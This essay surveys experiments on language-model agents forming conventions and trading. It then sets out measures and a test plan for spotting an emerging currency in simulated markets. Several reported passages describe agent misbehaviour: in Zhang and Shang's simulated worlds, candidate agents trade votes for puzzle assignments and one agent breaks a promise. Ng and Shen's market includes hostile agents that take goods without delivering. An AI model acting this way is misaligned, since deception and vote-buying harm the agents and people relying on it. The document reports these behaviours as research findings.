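The fastest convergence comes from agents built on language models. In the naming game, two randomly paired agents each choose a name from a list. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game with groups of 24 agents and ten letters as names. Each agent gained 100 points if the two names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents saw their last five interactions, and their instructions did not mention a wider population.

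With three of the four models tested, whole groups agreed on one letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 took about the same number of rounds per agent to agree.

They favoured some letters over others, though. When the only options were Q and M, single agents with no history had no clear preference, yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. The bias arose from how agents reacted to their experience. They nearly always repeated a name that had just worked and switched after one that had failed, but when their recent results were mixed, they leaned towards M. Asking one agent which good it would accept as money could therefore miss a preference that appears only in a group.

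Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a name and added committed agents, which always used the other name. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

| Model | Agents in the group | To overturn Q | To overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
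| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The tipping point was about 25% in a comparable experiment with people. Llama 3.1 groups that began with Q abandoned it without any pressure. A convention's stability depends on the model and on which convention is established and which is challenging it, so no single percentage describes it.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended this to every pair drawn from eight names, using four newer open-weight models. In populations where every agent ran the same DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could move everyone from one name to another, but moving them back took more than 63%. Some changes happened spontaneously, and others were impossible with a committed group of any size. The share needed to tip a population also varied with its size and stabilized only in large populations, so a test with two dozen agents may give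 the wrong figure for a market of thousands.

They also found that some changes are easier in two steps. A minority that can't move a population directly from one name to another may be able to do it through a third. Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate name needed less total commitment than the direct change. Still, a two-step change might offer a way out of the "nobody accepts" equilibrium. Agents that would never start accepting a useless token might first adopt a useful good as money, then move to tokens that represent it.

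Critics doubt that these agents are really negotiating, because the models may be reproducing a published result from naming experiments in their training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that knowledge of the game does not indicate which name to choose, and they found the same biased agreement when the names were random strings of characters.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested a simpler explanation with groups of 24 agents. When every agent saw the ten names in the same order, agents using the same model tended to favour the same names from the start, so they had little to negotiate. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, groups using seven of the eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and groups using the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues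 had already shuffled their lists, so this criticism applies less to their result. In a market, listing apples first in every agent's instructions could help make apples the currency.

### From names to money

These experiments are better evidence of which medium agents would choose, and how firmly they would keep to it, than of whether they would adopt one at all. The naming game requires each agent to say some name, whereas an agent in a barter market can refuse everything it doesn't want to use. If the other agents do the same, it has no reason to start accepting goods just to trade them on.

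The feedback is also far clearer in the naming game. Agents find out at once whether they matched, and once most of them agree, nearly every interaction succeeds. In a market where $x$ is 0.1 and 20% of traders accept tokens, accepting a token is the right choice when production is free. But a token holder still fails to buy anything in 98% of meetings, compared with 99% for someone trying to barter. An agent could expect about 20 purchases from a thousand meetings with tokens and 10 from a thousand by barter, and luck would typically shift either number by three or four. Agents that switch after every failure, as the language models did, would drop the token almost immediately.

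The naming game's tipping shares don't transfer to money either. In that game, switching to a new name benefits an agent only when more than half of its partners use it. Committed groups of 21% still succeeded because the other agents reacted so strongly to a few recent mismatches. With money, switching can become worthwhile at a far lower share (10% or 16% in the examples above), but agents may take much longer to notice that use has reached that share. The tipping point in a real system also depends on who meets whom. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites work showing that the structure of group encounters changes this point, and experiments with people in which measurable features of the population predicted it.

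Committed agents also lose more in a market. Repeating an unpopular name loses an agent some points, but an agent that always accepts tokens has to hand over real goods for them and may be left with tokens that nobody wants. Few traders would do this for long unless someone compensated them. An operator may unintentionally support a medium in this way by running a dealer that buys apples from anyone, charging a fee payable in apples, or including scripted traders that accept every offer. A designer should calculate the combined market share of these sources, because it may already exceed the threshold.

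## Language-model agents that trade

Agents built on language models already know about money, so what matters is whether they act on that knowledge in a market without it.

Rohit and Imas wanted to know whether AI agents would need money. Agents can search and negotiate without tiring, so they might find enough willing partners to make barter work even with many goods. The experiment had as many goods as agents. Each agent started with its own good and wanted another. In every round, each agent took one action by sending the software a structured command. An agent succeeded if it got the good it wanted.

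Barter worked with very few agents, but the success rate fell below 50% by the time there were 8 to 12. Adding a central planner helped only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs started a few more trades, but the improvement did not carry over to larger groups, and the IOUs did not become money. The success rate reached 100% when Rohit and Imas introduced both money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers.

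### How bad the barter result was

Rohit and Imas blame the growing number of possible partners. Eight agents can form 28 pairs, and 12 can form 66. But a success rate just below 50% could reflect either poor or skilful trading, depending on what each agent wanted.

If the software assigned wants at random among N agents, the agent that owns what Ann wants would have a 1 in N − 1 chance of wanting what she owns. Direct swaps would then satisfy about 14% of agents in a group of 8 and 9% in a group of 12, so a success rate of 40% would mean that the agents were doing a lot of indirect trade. If the software instead paired agents that wanted each other's goods, direct swaps could satisfy everyone, and 40% would be a poor result.

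The rules on accepting goods matter even more. If agents could accept only the good they wanted, no good could have become a medium of exchange, whatever the agents knew about money. The essay describes the agents only as state-of-the-art, so anyone relying on this result would need to check the published code for the models, the number of rounds and whether agents could accept goods they did not want.

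The planner's weak performance is more surprising. Suppose Dan joins Ann, Ben and Cleo with some figs. Cleo now wants the figs, and Dan wants Ann's apples, so the four form a loop. If Ann first swaps her apples for Cleo's toothbrush, neither has what she wants, but Ann can then swap with Ben while Cleo swaps with Dan, and all four are satisfied. As long as exactly one agent wants each good, two batches of simultaneous swaps are enough for a loop of any length. A planner that knew what everyone had and wanted could therefore have quickly given everyone what they wanted, if the rules allowed such swaps and the agents followed instructions.

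### Why the IOUs stayed IOUs

One of Rohit's readers asked whether the agents had failed to persuade each other to accept IOUs as payment, had suggested the idea and then dropped it, or had run into trouble transferring the IOUs. Rohit replied, "They never made the leap", and added that the agents went no further unless someone explicitly told them to use money.

These explanations have different consequences for a designer. If some agents offered IOUs as payment and others refused them, the market was stuck in the equilibrium where nobody accepts them, and a few agents scripted to accept IOUs might have shifted it. If the software made transfers difficult, we learn little about the agents from the result. Rohit's reply suggests instead that the agents hardly tried, in which case a line in their instructions might be enough to start a currency.

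A related essay, *Homo Agenticus*, suggests why agents might not try. It describes them as "autarkic by default", meaning that they would rather complete a job alone than trade, negotiate or wait. It says they also follow instructions to the letter where a person might improvise. An agent told to get chickens would then look for chickens and not think about how the whole market could pay for things. These are one writer's impressions from many small experiments, but they fit the result.

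### What the exchange contributed

The 100% success rate doesn't show how much money helped, because Rohit and Imas added a central exchange at the same time. The eight agents could each trade with the exchange instead of with one another, which would have meant 28 possible pairings. The exchange received 23 messages and sent 23, and prices stayed fixed throughout.

Fixed prices probably made the task easier. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language-model traders did not reliably reach the competitive equilibrium, where supply matches demand. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) found that such markets can fail when agents know too much about each other. It tested auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named a price once. When agents knew only the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost, groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents captured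 95% of the possible gains and groups of Grok 4.7 agents captured 97%. When agents knew the exact values and costs, they demanded better prices for themselves and fewer trades went through, so the shares fell to 64% for Claude and 62% for Grok.

Agents can also use money without a formal exchange. In Project Deal, Anthropic gave each agent $100 to spend, and the agents negotiated 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Language-model agents have little trouble using a currency that someone gives them, so their difficulty seems to be in starting one.

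### Barter between newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Rohit and Imas's experiment with newer models, but recent models can barter very well in pairs. Erdogan and colleagues gave two agents stocks of two goods, so that each preferred the good the other had plenty of. The agents could exchange up to eight messages and make one trade. Each agent could see what the other held, but how much it knew about the other's tastes varied.

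When each agent knew which good its partner preferred, pairs of GPT-6 Sol agents captured 98% of the possible gains. When they knew the exact value of each good to their partner, this fell to 91%, because they used the information to bargain for a larger share of a smaller total. For Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the same change raised the figure from 72% to 86%.

In one market, giving agents more information about each other improved trade, but only up to a point. Two Claude Sonnet 5 agents that knew only their own values swapped one unit for one, which captured half the possible gains. When they knew each other's preferences, they swapped two for two and captured all the gains. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent got two units for one, which was better for that agent but reduced the total to 75% of the possible gains. A designer who wants barter to work well, so that agents have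 less need for money, could start by telling agents what their partners prefer without giving exact values, then check whether this suits the model.

This experiment can't show whether agents would adopt a medium of exchange, because they have nobody else to trade with afterwards. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, studied a larger barter market with 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents, three goods and 200 rounds, but it also gave agents little reason to want money.

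Each agent there makes one good and benefits from consuming the other two. Any two agents that make different goods therefore have a double coincidence of wants, and the software connects every agent to at least three makers of each good it needs. Goods also spoil. At the start of each round, the software removes a fifth of an agent's stock of each good and rounds the rest down to a whole number, so five apples become four, and a single apple saved to spend in the next round disappears. The agents don't need a common measure of value either, because the software shows them the recent average exchange rate for every pair of goods.

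The main problem for language-model agents that trade is trust, since an agent can take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen compared several remedies, including reputation scores and binding contracts. The most robust was a mediator, a neutral part of the software that carries out trades for agents that choose to use it. Even under the hostile agents' most effective attack, honest agents' utility fell by only 13.3% and the market did not collapse. Barter between language-model agents can therefore last a long time if the market is designed for it.

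### Removing a unit of value

An experiment in *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) shows what may happen when a designer removes a useful unit. It used 24 simulated worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models. Each world had six identical agents and lasted up to 25 days. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for each call to its language model, and stopped running when it had none left.

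The six agents earned energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 or 34 units, but there were only three puzzles a day for all of them. In the 12 main worlds, agents made about 23 model calls a day. At that rate, an agent that earned nothing would have run out of energy on the eighth day. The agents could talk, hold elections and give each other energy. Their instructions did not recommend any social or economic strategy.

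The agents transferred energy 86 times in the main worlds, though never in two of them. Most transfers were small, averaging 1.6 units. Thirty-four went to agents that had too little energy for the next daily charge, and 32 of those gave the recipient enough to cover it. Zhang and Shang also counted 18 loans that the borrower repaid within a day. Energy was useful in itself, so agents had a reason to accept it even if they never meant to pass it on. These transfers are therefore evidence of aid and credit, but not of money.

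In an extra world without puzzles, no agent tried to transfer energy to another, although the agents posted 76 public messages and chose leaders, who selected supplies for the group. Zhang and Shang conclude that balances, conversation and a way to transfer energy are not enough to start substantial transfers without productive work. But this was a single world, and all six agents stopped because they reached a separate limit on model calls while they still had energy, so they may have had no reason to ask for more.

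Zhang and Shang then changed four worlds with puzzles so that running out of energy no longer stopped agents, who could still see their balances and transfer energy. Agents made 1 transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in four matched worlds where energy mattered.

The agents kept making deals, but now they bartered votes for work. In these worlds, an elected leader assigned the puzzles. Candidates made 36 promises to give particular agents a puzzle if elected. In five cases, a candidate asked for a vote in return for a puzzle, received the vote, won and assigned the puzzle as agreed.

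A designer who makes a coin worthless to stop payments could easily miss deals like these. Someone watching only the energy balances would have seen one transfer and might have concluded that the agents had stopped trading. Before removing a unit of value, it makes sense to list everything else agents can give or withhold, such as tasks, permissions, votes and access to tools.

Agents promised puzzles only when the elected leader had the power to assign them. They made ten such promises in those worlds and none in the half of the main worlds where the leader had only a title and the software assigned puzzles at random. A designer could prevent such deals by not letting agents assign tasks, but worlds with random assignment had on average 2.7 more days when puzzles went unassigned.

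The promises did not amount to a currency. Each one named a particular recipient and election, so it would have been hard to pass on. They were also uncertain. Candidates kept nine of the 36 and clearly broke one, and the rest lapsed, for example because the candidate lost. Elsewhere in the experiment, a candidate promised another agent one of the three puzzles and first choice of category, but gave the puzzles to others after winning. It later admitted breaking the promise.

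### Whether promises replaced energy

The table shows why the evidence that the agents switched from energy to promises is weaker than the totals suggest. Each row compares two worlds where energy was useless with two matched worlds where it mattered.

| Model family | Change in energy transfers | Change in promises of puzzles | Change in votes exchanged for puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −39 | 0 | 0 |
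| DeepSeek | −1 | +27 | +3 |

Neither family clearly replaced energy transfers with promises. Almost all of the fall in transfers was among GPT agents, whose promises did not rise. Promises rose only among DeepSeek agents, which had hardly used energy as payment to begin with.

The matched worlds already had nine promises, and their agents did not last as long. When energy was useless, all agents survived the full 25 days, but in the main worlds agents were active for only 44% of the possible days. If the matched worlds were typical of the main worlds, promises per active agent-day did not quite double, even though the total rose fourfold.

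Once energy had no use in these worlds, it was a token that everyone could see and transfer. Across the four worlds, the agents transferred it once in 100 days of simulated time. This is some of the best evidence that language-model agents do not automatically turn a worthless token into money, but the agents had little to buy. Puzzles were the main scarce good, and although the leader could give them away, agents could not buy them from a range of sellers.

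### Gems and tokens

In 2024 the company Altera announced that agents in Project Sid, its simulation of AI societies in the game Minecraft, had agreed to use gems as a common currency. If so, they did what Rohit and Imas's agents did not. However, the project's technical report gives results on specialised roles, collective rules and the spread of culture and religion, but not on how widely gems circulated. The announcement alone doesn't show how many agents accepted gems they had no use for, or whether those agents ever spent them.

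Talk of tokens on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents can post, is even weaker evidence. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 122,438 posts from soon after the site's launch in January 2026 and found that market activity was one of the main themes, but posts about markets don't show that any agents traded. The agents also rarely had sustained conversations, which would make it hard to negotiate or build up credit. Many of them run as assistants on people's own devices, so their talk of tokens may reflect their owners' interest in cryptocurrency.

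Zhang and Shang searched agents' messages for wording that resembled a promise and found 169 matches, but these included requests and hypothetical suggestions. They counted 54 promises in an audit that required each one to name the candidate, the recipient, the task and the election. A search of Moltbook for words like "token" and "payment" would probably exaggerate the amount of trade in the same way.

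### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the agents could do. Zhang and Shang's agents could give energy with one command, and the recipient benefited at once, whereas an IOU becomes useful as money only after several agents are willing to accept it. Agents have no use for a medium of exchange if they trade in pairs and only once, or if they make three goods and all want each other's products. Of these experiments, only Rohit and Imas's barter market may have had loops of wants, in which each agent wants the next one's good, that make indirect trade worthwhile. Its result still depends on whether agents could accept goods they didn't want.

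The length of a run can also change the conclusion. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a town of 100 language-model agents that used official money. The correlation between the agents' starting and later wealth rankings was 0.964 after two simulated weeks, 0.832 after 12 weeks, and 0.752 after 26 weeks in a single run. Someone who stopped after two weeks would have concluded that the ranking was fixed, and could miss a slowly spreading currency in the same way.

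The town also suggests that a currency might spread slowly even after agents begin to accept it. Regmi and colleagues gave 20 of the agents 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen simulated days later, the agents had spent only 3–4% of the money, compared with the 20–50% typical of human households.

The effect of memory is less clear. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, whereas replacing the language model changed all of them. But the town had official money and businesses with menu prices, so its agents could trade without remembering much. One of Rohit's readers suggested that in a barter market, an agent might need to remember failed trades before it looked for an alternative. Memory could also reduce the need for money. Ng and Shen's agents had a record of how often each partner had kept its side of a trade, which could help them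 decide whom to trust without tokens.

Prompts seem to affect agents more when they give instructions than when they only change labels. Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive in four worlds and replaced political terms with neutral symbols in four others. Neither change much affected how often agents rescued each other or competed for office. Designers should therefore not expect to prevent a currency just by avoiding words like "money" and "price".

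An instruction to use a particular object as money is different. If every agent receives it, each has a reason to expect the others to accept that object, which could take a market past the acceptance threshold in one step. A ban could accidentally have the same effect. If every agent's instructions forbid using apples as currency, all the agents learn that the designer thought apples were the good most likely to become one.

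## Testing a design for an emerging currency

A designer has to run the agents and look for a currency in the log of their trades, because reading the rules isn't enough to know whether one will appear. Each agent and each unit of each good needs an identifier in the log, which must also record when an agent uses up a unit. The log should also include offers that nobody accepted and the messages that agents sent.

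### Five measures

An agent is a non-user of a good if the agent gets no reward from consuming that good. For example, Anns are non-users of toothbrushes. A designer can then calculate five things for each good.

- The share of its acceptances that non-users make. Every swap contains two acceptances, one for each good that changes hands.
- The number of times a unit changes hands before someone uses it. This still works in a market like Fruit Market, where every agent can eat both fruits and so nobody is a non-user.
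- How long non-users hold a unit. This is the number of units they hold divided by the number they accept per period.
- The share of offers quoted in it, including refused offers and prices that agents mention in messages. Agents may quote prices in apples and pay in something else.
- The number of pairs of goods that trade through it. If an agent swaps figs for apples and then the apples for chickens, figs and chickens have traded through apples. In a market with ten goods, the other nine form 36 pairs, and most of those would trade through apples if apples were money.

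### A worked example

The market with Anns, Bens and Cleos is good for testing these measures, because we can calculate from theory what agents hold in each steady state, and so how many swaps of each kind they make. Suppose there are 100 agents of each type. When Bens refuse apples, half the Anns hold apples. Each of those 50 has a one-in-three chance of meeting a Cleo, which gives 50/3 ≈ 16.7 swaps of apples for toothbrushes per period. The other figures come from the same calculation.

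| Swap | Who takes a good for resale | Swaps per period if Bens refuse apples | Swaps per period if Bens accept apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's apples for Cleo's toothbrush | Ann | 16.7 | 13.8 |
| Ann's toothbrush for Ben's chicken | nobody | 16.7 | 13.8 |
| Ann's apples for Ben's chicken | Ben | 0 | 9.8 |
| Ben's apples for Cleo's toothbrush | nobody | 0 | 9.8 |

If Bens refuse apples, Anns and Bens each accept 16.7 toothbrushes per period. Of the two, only Anns don't use toothbrushes, so non-users accept 50% of them. Cleos accept all the apples and Anns accept all the chickens. Both accept these goods to eat, so the non-users' share of each is zero.

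If Bens accept apples, the shares for toothbrushes and apples become

$$\frac{13.8}{13.8+13.8+9.8} \approx 37\%, \qquad \frac{9.8}{13.8+9.8+9.8} \approx 29\%.$$

The share for chickens stays at zero. The other measures change too.

| Measure | Good | Bens refuse apples | Bens accept apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances by non-users | toothbrushes | 50% | 37% |
| | apples | 0% | 29% |
| | chickens | 0% | 0% |
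| Times a unit changes hands | toothbrushes | 2 | 1.6 |
| | apples | 1 | 1.4 |
| | chickens | 1 | 1 |
| Periods a non-user holds a unit | toothbrushes | 3 | 4.2 |
| | apples | none held | 3 |

When a second currency joins toothbrushes, the toothbrushes' share falls and they circulate more slowly. Someone who tracked only toothbrushes would wrongly conclude that they were falling out of use as a currency.

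The measures have to be calculated separately for each good, because adding up all the goods would hide the change completely. Non-users make exactly 25% of all acceptances in both steady states. Every good that an agent takes for resale leads to one later swap in which both agents get what they want, so a non-user makes one of the two acceptances in half of all swaps and neither in the other half.

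Real logs also need cleaning to remove swaps of identical goods. QuantEcon recorded the trades of its simulated agents in the market where Bens should refuse apples. Per period, 16% of Anns swapped apples for a toothbrush and 15% of Bens swapped a chicken for one, but another 9% of Anns swapped one toothbrush for another. Removing those toothbrush-for-toothbrush swaps lowers the non-users' share from about 62% to about 52%, close to the theoretical 50%.

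### Choosing an alarm level

An alarm set at 30% or 50% would miss the apples. The alarm also has to work when only some Bens accept apples. The next table shows how the non-users' share of apple acceptances in the steady state depends on the Bens' behavior, assuming the Anns and Cleos trade correctly.

| Share of offered apples that Bens accept | Non-users' share of apple acceptances |
|---|---|
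| 5% | 4% |
| 13% | 10% |
| 37% | 19% |
| 100% | 29% |

The top row shows what to expect from Bens that have learned to refuse apples but still explore by choosing at random one time in ten. The 37% row matches the rate at which people offered to take apples in the second half of Ochs and Duffy's sessions. An alarm set at 10% would therefore stay off when Bens are only exploring and go off when a minority of them use apples as money.

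The designer also needs a minimum number of trades, because otherwise one or two unusual trades could set off the alarm for a good that almost nobody uses. In a sample of 200 apple acceptances, if the true share is 4%, the measured share typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points, so it would very rarely reach 10% by chance. In this market, 200 acceptances take about 12 periods if Bens refuse apples and 6 if they accept them.

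A designer who wants no currency should expect this alarm to go off for toothbrushes even under fundamental play. A designer willing to tolerate toothbrushes as a currency can exclude them and monitor the other goods. The 10% level suits this market. For another market, the designer could script some agents to refuse every good they don't use and others to accept one good for resale, then set the alarm level between the two results.

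### How simulations decide that a good is money

Researchers who simulate the emergence of money need a test for when it has emerged, and one of the strictest comes from Howitt and Clower's *The Emergence of Economic Organization*. In their simulation, 2,160 traders can trade only through shops, and each shop deals in two of the ten goods. A trader who makes one good and wants another can trade through a third good by visiting two shops that both deal in it. If one good is money, all the traders use it this way except the fifth who make it or want it, so the maximum is 1,728. Howitt and Clower count a good as money only if the number of traders using it stays within 1% of that maximum for ten simulated years in a row.

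A fully developed market emerged in just over 90% of the simulation's 6,000 runs, and in more than 99% of those, one good also became money. The exception was when shops had no overhead costs, where this happened less than 3% of the time. A small fixed cost of running each market can therefore determine the result, so a test should include any such cost that the real system will have. The goods in the simulation spoiled every week, but traders visited both shops in the same week. A designer should therefore keep watching perishable goods if agents can make two trades before the goods spoil.

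This test is too strict to use as an alarm, because two goods that each served half the market would both fail it. It also requires a currency to last, and some don't. Yasutomi (1998), in *Money and Time*, simulated 50 agents that each made a different good and wanted another chosen at random. Under pure barter they hardly traded. Yasutomi then had them also accept any good that they believed at least $X$ agents would accept, and the results depended on $X$.

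- Below 12, one good eventually became money, and consumption rose sharply as soon as it did. (At 0 or 1, agents accepted nearly everything and needed no money.)
- From 13 to 20, no money arose, but if Yasutomi started the agents off with one, they kept using it.
- Above 20, even money that Yasutomi supplied collapsed. At 21, this took about 50 turns, where a turn gives each agent one chance to trade.

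When agents could adjust their own $X$ based on how well they did, money repeatedly appeared and collapsed. Agents with a low $X$ sometimes mistook an ordinary good for money and did worse because they carried it around. Agents with a middling $X$ avoided that mistake and still benefited from the existing money, so their numbers grew. But when acceptance of the money happened to dip below their thresholds, they stopped accepting it too, and the currency collapsed.

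Górski, Drożdż and Oświęcimka studied a version of this model in *Modelling Emergence of Money* and found that one money could also replace another, which they call money switching. Switching occurred only within a narrow range of thresholds and was visible only in long enough runs, where long stable periods gave way to shorter ones with frequent switches.

In this version, each agent scores how much every good is wanted. The scores average 1, and an agent accepts a good it doesn't need if the score exceeds a threshold. Agents raise the score of a good they failed to get, and trading partners average their scores. Oświęcimka, Drożdż and colleagues (2013), in *Multiscaling edge effects in an agent-based money emergence model*, count a good as money if it has the highest average score and keeps that position for many trades, if it changes hands relatively often, and if trade is taking place.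 With a threshold of 1, goods lost the lead very quickly. With a threshold of 2.5, one good often stayed in the lead for thousands of turns, and sometimes for as many as 35,000.

Gębarowski, Drożdż and colleagues (2014) found in *Competition of Commodities for the Status of Money in an Agent–based Model* that two goods typically alternated as money. When they measured how long currencies last, they ignored any lead shorter than ten turns. A designer needs a similar minimum, or every brief lead will count as a currency.

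Among leads longer than 1,000 turns, Gębarowski and colleagues found no typical length. At a threshold of 2.5, the probability of a lead lasting $\tau$ turns was proportional to about $\tau^{-1.06}$. This makes leads of 10,000 to 100,000 turns almost as common as leads of 1,000 to 10,000, so a currency that has led for 10,000 turns may keep its lead for much longer or may soon lose it. According to *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, the lengths in a model by Donangelo and Sneppen instead follow a stretched exponential, a curve that makes extremely long leads much rarer.

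Currencies are unstable in Yasutomi's model, where agents copy each other's opinions by design, but they can also be unstable without this copying. Vázquez (2009), in *Scale Invariance, Bounded Rationality and Non-Equilibrium Economics*, found that agents that take whichever action most improves their own position at each step can start using a good as money, and that this state can be unstable. These models don't show how often currencies would collapse among trained agents, but they are a good reason to calculate the five measures in successive windows of time. An average over a whole run would make two goods that take turns as money look like two that each circulate moderately.

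### A test plan

One run without a currency means little, because luck can decide whether a currency appears and which good becomes one. In Howitt and Clower's simulation, a good that cost more to trade sometimes became money because enough shops dealing in it happened to open early. If no currency appears in 20 independent runs, the true share of runs that produce one could still be as high as 14% (at the 95% confidence level). It takes about 60 runs, all without a currency, to lower that limit to 5%.

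Designers should also test more than one kind of learner. One kind of program may find an indirect route that another misses in the same market, as the genetic algorithms that found the speculative equilibrium showed. A sensible minimum is to test the agents the designer plans to use, a simpler learner, and a learner that plans ahead. For agents built on language models, this means trying several models and several versions of the instructions.

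A designer can also check what agents would do in situations that never came up. QuantEcon lists the decision each type of agent would make for every combination of its own good and its partner's, even if no such meeting took place. A designer can do the same by offering every good to each trained agent. If a log contains no resale of apples, it may be because nobody would accept them or because nobody happened to offer them, and only refusal suggests that apples are not becoming a currency.

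To choose the length of a run, the designer can keep doubling it until the measures stop changing, then continue for at least as long again. In one of Ochs and Duffy's sessions, listed in Rouchier (2003), Bens offered to take apples 6% of the time in the first half and 32% in the second. If everyone else had traded correctly, the non-users' share of apple acceptances would have been about 5% at the first rate and 18% at the second. An alarm set at 10% could have detected this change, but not if the test had stopped halfway.

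The number of goods should vary too. A test with three goods can't show whether a medium is in general use, since only one pair of goods could trade through it. A designer could run tests with three, five and ten goods, keeping wants in loops each time.

Memory could help or hinder a currency, so the designer could compare agents that remember nothing, agents that remember their own trades, and agents that can read a shared log. If agents with more memory resell goods less often but make more one-way transfers, they may have replaced a currency with credit.

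If a currency does appear, the next step is to stop it from circulating and see whether another good replaces it. If the currency is toothbrushes, for example, the designer can let whoever first receives one use it but not pass it on. This is better than deleting toothbrushes, which would change what agents want as well as how they trade. A Ben would have no reason to trade without them. With the restriction in place, the designer can measure how long another good takes to reach the alarm level and how much consumption falls in the meantime. The good with the second-highest share before the change is the obvious one to watch, because two goods often compete in Gębarowski and colleagues' simulations. If a replacement appears every time, banning individual goods won't achieve much.

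If no currency appears, the designer can try to start one by adding a few agents that always accept the same object. These agents need a steady supply of goods to trade for it. Starting with one such agent and adding more shows how many it takes before the others accept it too. The non-users' share should exclude the added agents' acceptances, because these would raise the share whatever the other agents did.

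The designer should then remove these agents and keep watching. In Yasutomi's middle range, a market that never produced money on its own kept using it once it had started. Such a market would pass every ordinary test, yet a single promotion, fee or careless instruction could start a lasting currency.

### False alarms

Stockpiling can look like the use of money. An agent may take twenty apples because it will need them later, or because it has learned to accept anything that is easy to store. In both cases it holds the apples for a long time and trades few of them again. A designer should count an agent as a user of a good if it might want the good later in the run, even if it has no use for it now.

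Middlemen are harder to tell apart from people spending money, because they do pass goods on, as the resellers in Fruit Market did. But more agents accept money for resale, and more pairs of goods trade through it. In Howitt and Clower's market, four in five traders use the money to exchange one good for another. If three agents make nearly all the resales of apples and their buyers eat the apples, those three are probably middlemen. The alarm is still useful in that case, because a good with such reliable buyers may later become money.

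Gifts raise the count if the software logs every transfer as an acceptance, because an agent that receives a toothbrush it didn't ask for has given up nothing. The non-users' share should therefore count only transfers in which the recipient gave something in return. The designer should examine one-way transfers separately, since some will be loans or halves of larger deals.

### Misses and messages

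The measures can also miss a currency. If 20 agents in a market of 1,000 use apples as money among themselves, the average for the whole market will barely change, so the designer should repeat the calculation for groups that trade with each other often. Agents can also spend a good as money when they have a use for it. If Ben takes five toothbrushes, uses one and trades away four, he never counts as a non-user, but the four he trades away will raise the average number of times a unit changes hands.

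Promises are even easier to miss. If Ben gives Cleo Ann's promise of apples in exchange for a toothbrush, the log of goods contains two apparent gifts, a toothbrush from Cleo to Ben and apples from Ann to Cleo, and only the messages connect them. A designer could look for deliveries to an agent that has never given the sender anything, then search the messages for a debt that would explain them.

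Messages alone aren't enough to show that a payment happened, because agents talk about payments that never happen. Zhang and Shang found this when they searched for promise-like wording, so they linked all 3,954 messages to the software's records and set rules for what counted. A loan, for example, needed both a message that mentioned a debt and a transfer back within a day.

Rules like these can be too narrow. A one-day limit misses a loan repaid on the third day, so it makes sense to try several limits and see how much the count changes. Agents may also settle into a routine and stop mentioning their debts, so the search has to run both from messages to the transfers they describe and from unexplained transfers back to earlier messages. If no message explains some regular one-way transfers, the designer can block them in a copy of the run. If the recipients then stop supplying goods to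 the senders, or to someone else, the transfers were probably payments.

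## Choosing a restriction and counting its cost

If a test shows that a good is turning into a currency, the designer has to decide whether and how to stop it. The table compares seven options. The costs are for the three-good market with Anns, Bens and Cleos, where each agent consumes an average of 0.167 times per period if only toothbrushes circulate and 0.236 times if apples do too.

| Option | What it blocks | Cost in the three-good market | How agents could get round it |
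|---|---|---|---|
| No resale | indirect trade | all trade stops | sell whole accounts, or pay outside the system |
| Goods that expire | long-term saving | small if goods expire slowly, all trade if they expire at once | use a longer-lasting good, or trade twice before the good expires |
| Limit on holdings | hoarding | none, since agents already hold one unit each | spread goods over several accounts |
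| Charge for holding | hoarding, and some circulation | depends on which good replaces the charged one | switch to a good with a lower charge |
| Central matching | the need for a medium | none, and consumption can rise to 1 | keep the easiest trades out of the system |
| Public record | the need for a medium | none if everyone gives, and consumption can rise to 0.333 | return under a new name, or trade balances |
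| Official currency with limits | the need for an unofficial one | grows with the number of tokens | sell the currency outside the system |

### Banning resale, and what could replace it

Under a no-resale rule, agents can accept only goods they will use. No two of Ann, Ben and Cleo want each other's goods, so nobody trades and consumption is zero.

The rule costs much less where direct swaps are common. In Fruit Market, for example, it would stop only the resellers.

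Software that can arrange three-way swaps makes resale unnecessary. Each period, it groups one Ann, one Ben and one Cleo, and gives Ann the chicken, Cleo the apples and Ben the toothbrush. All three consume and make new goods. With equal numbers of each type, everyone therefore consumes once per period, six times as often as when randomly paired agents use toothbrushes as money.

Much of this gain comes from not having to search. When agents choose their partners but trade in pairs, as in the version by Corbae and colleagues, they consume every second period. The three-way swap lets them consume every period because the toothbrush goes straight from Cleo to Ben without passing through Ann.

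Software that handles only small trading loops can still leave most agents without a trade. Suppose 12 agents each have one good, and each good is wanted by exactly one other agent, chosen at random. Direct swaps satisfy about one of the 12 on average. Allowing three-way swaps satisfies about one more, and so does each additional agent allowed in a loop.

A public record works without a central planner if agents are allowed to give goods away. If every Cleo gives a toothbrush to any Ben she meets, and can immediately make another, Bens consume one period in three. This beats both kinds of money in the random market, but it depends on everyone continuing to give.

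### Expiry, limits and charges

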